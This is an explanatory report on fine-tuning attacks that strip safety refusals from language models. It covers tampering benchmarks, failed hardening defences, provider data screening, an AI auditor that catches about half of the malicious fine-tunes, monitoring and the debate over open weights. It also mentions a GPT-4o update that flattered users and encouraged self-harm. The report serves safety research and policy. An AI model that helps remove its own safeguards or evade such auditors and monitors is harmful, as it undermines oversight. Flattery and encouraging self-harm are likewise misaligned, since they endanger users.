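The limit on lost ability mattered a great deal. When the team chose settings for harmfulness alone, one kind of fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model much less useful, so Zhan and colleagues were right to measure usefulness. The limit is somewhat imprecise because the team used 560 questions. For a model scoring 45%, chance alone can move the score by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 4.5 points the limit allows.

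Harmless fine-tuning again raised harmfulness, but much less than malicious tampering did. The safety-trained Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A typical developer would probably see a score below 0.35, since the team had searched for the most damaging settings.

Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, so the team also tested two larger ones, with 30 trials per attack. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 compared with 0.83. Under a second kind, tried only on Qwen, the two sizes scored 0.88 and 0.89. Larger size gave no protection in these tests. The rise in Llama's score might fit Ji and colleagues' claim that larger models drift back more strongly, but a more capable model also writes more specific and convincing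 answers, which raises its score even if it refuses just as often.

TamperBench covers only defences that work by making a model refuse. Models that never learned the dangerous knowledge are outside its scope.

### Attempts to harden models

One of the defended models in TamperBench used TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama 3 8B. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only 24% with a grader that allowed for this. TAR's benefit looked much larger with a second grader, where the average score after malicious tampering was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that benefit may reflect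 a weaker model giving worse answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Four defences left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score to 7–9% while harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or above. Their own version of TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

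The team had used the default settings from each defence's original paper, which might have been unfair to some. So they tuned two defences against a weakened attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. One then reduced Qwen3-8B's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack. These defences may be useful against careless or half-hearted tampering, but a determined attacker can get past them.

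All of these methods start from a model that has already finished its general training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead inserted short notes throughout the original training text, each labelling the passage before it as safe or unsafe. In a small artificial test world, the resulting model gave harmful responses 2.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 43.2% for a model trained on the same text without the notes. In models trained on real text, the method also made both harmless and harmful fine-tuning less effective at weakening safety. Those models had only 1.7 billion weights, and Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker uses a fine-tuning service and has no direct access to the weights.

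## What follows for fine-tuning services and released weights

Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's refusals without having its weights. If a paying customer can do that, keeping a model's weights secret may protect the public less than it appears to. Peter Henderson and the rest of the team behind the ten-example study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 made this argument in a January 2024 policy brief published by Stanford HAI. They consider a closed model that customers can fine-tune nearly as risky as an open-weight one.

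### Closed and open models compared

OpenAI had argued that models like GPT-3.5 were not high-risk as long as the provider ruled out dangerous uses, checked for misuse and took reasonable precautions. Henderson's team replied that fine-tuning undoes the most important precaution, the trained refusals, and that this was "just as easy and affordable" with a closed model as with an open one. Policymakers were considering limits on the release of open models, including export controls, partly for safety reasons. The team wanted them to know that users could also remove the refusals from most closed models, and to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are public.

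The GPT-4 experiment strengthens this argument because GPT-4 was the strongest model of its time, so an attacker who removed its refusals would have had more capable help than any open-weight model could give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. During that gap, a badly guarded fine-tuning service can be more dangerous than released weights.

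The ease of removing refusals is only part of the risk of releasing weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model can identify its customers, watch for misuse, put filters around the model, and patch or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working, and anyone who runs one can switch off the filters that came with it.

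Henderson is also an author of the 2026 paper, and the two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. In January 2024, a fine-tuned closed model was about as easy to misuse as an open one, because providers did little to prevent it. Even then, Henderson's team conceded that closed models might later prove easier to protect, though doing so would reduce customers' privacy somewhat. A provider has an advantage only if it uses its powers, and it has to use them early, because withdrawing a model does not retract the answers it has already given.

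### Screening the data and testing the result

A provider can first check the training data. OpenAI promised to do so in 2023. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, screens the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training starts, and rejects the job if it finds any above a set severity, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Screening examples one at a time is not enough, because a set of examples that each look harmless can still weaken a model's refusals.

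The provider can then test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI now tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many of its answers in any category fail. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and refuses to deploy it if it produces too much harmful content. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

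A test of this kind would very probably have stopped the model that Zhan and colleagues made, since it answered plainly worded harmful requests. It should also catch some accidents, as in the Henderson team's example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that the training has removed its safety measures. Setting the threshold is difficult because ordinary, harmless training data also weakens refusals. A threshold strict enough to stop models that have lost a good part of their safety training would also block many honest customers.

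A fixed test also misses models that behave well on standard requests and badly on others. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a more flexible check. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 access to a customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It could read the data, question both models, run a standard safety test or adapt that test to what it found in the data. It ended each audit by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

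The team tested this auditor on eight malicious and five harmless models, all of which the team had trained through OpenAI's service. The malicious models were deliberately hard cases that had passed OpenAI's existing checks. The team audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the auditor caught the malicious models at three false-alarm rates, for four sets of tools.

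| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the main result, the tools catch 56.2% of malicious audits at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. If the provider allows no false alarms, the same tools catch only 6.2%, because one harmless audit scored at least as high as nearly all the malicious ones. The result for the smaller set of tools in the third row hardly changes between the first two columns, so that set may be the safer choice.

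One false alarm in 100 audits gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the audits covered only five models. Some of the alarms may also have been justified. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error to the auditor noticing real weaknesses that harmless training had accidentally caused, and a provider would probably want to know about those weaknesses.

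### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in practice

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost all customers are honest. If m is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the share of those that the auditor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m))

Suppose a provider trains 100,000 models and 100 of them are malicious. (The total is realistic for a service as large as OpenAI's, but the figure of 100 is invented.) With a detection rate of d = 56.2% and a false alarm rate of f = 1%, the auditor catches about 56 of the malicious models, misses about 44, and raises about 1,000 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 5% of the models it flags are malicious.

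If the true false-alarm rate were 5.4%, there would be about 5,400 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 100 would be real. At 0.2%, there would be about 200 false alarms, and more than a fifth of all the alarms would be real. The study is too small to show which rate a provider should expect.

A provider could not automatically ban every customer the auditor flags, but it could have people review a thousand flagged jobs out of 100,000. The audit would then cut the reviewers' work by 99% while still passing them over half of the difficult cases. Cruder attempts, such as a file of 340 openly harmful answers, should mostly fail at the earlier checks. The auditor is therefore useful as one layer among several, but it missed 44 models out of 100, which is too many for a provider to rely on it alone.

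### Monitoring use

The purpose of some models that pass these checks will become clear only when somebody uses them. Because the provider runs the model, it can inspect the requests and answers. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models from several companies, keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if an automatic classifier flags it. Bedrock keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for the same period. The rule for OpenAI's models excludes gpt-oss, whose weights anybody can run elsewhere without being monitored.

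Monitoring raises the privacy problem that Henderson's team foresaw. Businesses often fine-tune models on material they want to keep private, and AWS lets eligible customers of the OpenAI models ask it not to retain their data. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse late, especially when the provider analyses traffic afterwards, as AWS does here. Closing an account the next day does little to deter an attacker who needs only one long answer, though monitoring works better against someone who needs a model's help for weeks. Egler and colleagues left monitoring out of their study, so their detection rates don't measure how much it would add.

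### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is withdrawing the kind of fine-tuning access that made the GPT-4 experiment possible. According to its published timeline, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January 2027, about a week after the deadline for new jobs.

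There is no evidence that research on removing refusals led to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting had become "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore required fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention safety. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for use with coding agents and has some commercial interest in the idea that customers no longer need to train models, but the explanation is in OpenAI's own words.

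The timing doesn't suggest a safety motive either. OpenAI knew of Zhan and colleagues' results by late 2023 and still opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning for all developers in August 2024. The cost of checking customers' models may have contributed to the later decision, but OpenAI has not said so.

Other large providers continue to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in May 2026, so customers who left OpenAI's own platform could still fine-tune these models. That month, Microsoft also moved GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains on graded answers instead of examples, to what it calls "gated" general availability. The listing still mentions safety evaluations, but the detailed description of Microsoft's checks dates from when GPT-4o was its most advanced model for fine-tuning.

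Google offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes no safety check in its step-by-step instructions, and its example of an automatic evaluation grades fluency. Google may well run checks that it does not document there. Amazon offers fine-tuning for its own Nova models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and Sawers reports that Anthropic's Claude can be fine-tuned through Bedrock too. The policy question that Henderson's team raised therefore still applies after the end of OpenAI's service.

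### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

A developer that releases weights gives up every check described so far and has to judge the danger before release. Developers used to report how often the finished model refused harmful requests, but that rate is a poor measure of the danger when anyone can retrain the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore concludes that a serious assessment of an open-weight release must cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

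Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the company trained it with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhan and colleagues had got much the same result with GPT-4. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues thank Daniel Kang, whose lab produced the GPT-4 paper, for his feedback.

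The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best training methods. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. Zhan and colleagues had assumed an attacker with $245 who only had to remove refusals, while the team's attacker also tries to add ability.

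One biology test shows why the released model is the wrong thing to measure. The test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After the harmful training, it scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

In OpenAI's comparison, though, the altered model did no better overall than o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit. It never did better than o3 in hacking, where the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there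 were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level, and the company released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss more training and better tools than the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much it added to what was already available. But they may have underestimated its absolute ability, because their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better methods, since gpt-oss will remain in circulation after OpenAI shuts down o3 on 11 December 2026.

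Wallace and colleagues also warn about their own reasoning. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last open release, a series of small increases can reach the High level without any single release looking reckless. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their result covers one model from 2025 and doesn't show that the stronger open-weight models released since are safe.

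### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Tampering still worked on hardened models in TamperBench, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can make a model willing to answer, but it can't bring out knowledge the model never had.

The evidence on whether filtering training data works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which filtering the general training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological dangers. One of the filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Across the research, the effects of filtering seem to survive later tampering when a whole field of science or engineering is removed, but not when only toxic language or a narrow topic is.

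Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss as a failure of filtering. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks, because the comparison mainly tests the halving of biology data, which still left a lot of biology text, and does not isolate the effect of removing the hazardous text.

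Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out, because what attackers need to know overlaps with what programmers and defenders need to know. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to useful ones. The gpt-oss results suggest that much of the skill is general ability, which developers won't want to remove.

### Altered models and the case for open weights

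People who want a model without refusals usually don't have to train one. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also found versions trained for malicious tasks. The number of models is a poor measure of harm, since many users may just dislike being refused. The harm is clearer with image models, because altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

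There is nevertheless a strong case for releasing weights. Casper and colleagues say it widens research and makes power less concentrated, and note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. Research on refusals has benefited too, since the best explanation of why they are so fragile came from researchers who could measure the predictions of Llama and Gemma token by token. Open weights also let users keep a model regardless of what its provider decides. A business that fine-tuned Llama can keep its model indefinitely, while one that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will lose access in January.

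That permanence makes the timing of a release important. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. A fine-tuning service could be one of those stages. It would let the developer see how customers change the model and which safeguards fail, while the model can still be withdrawn.
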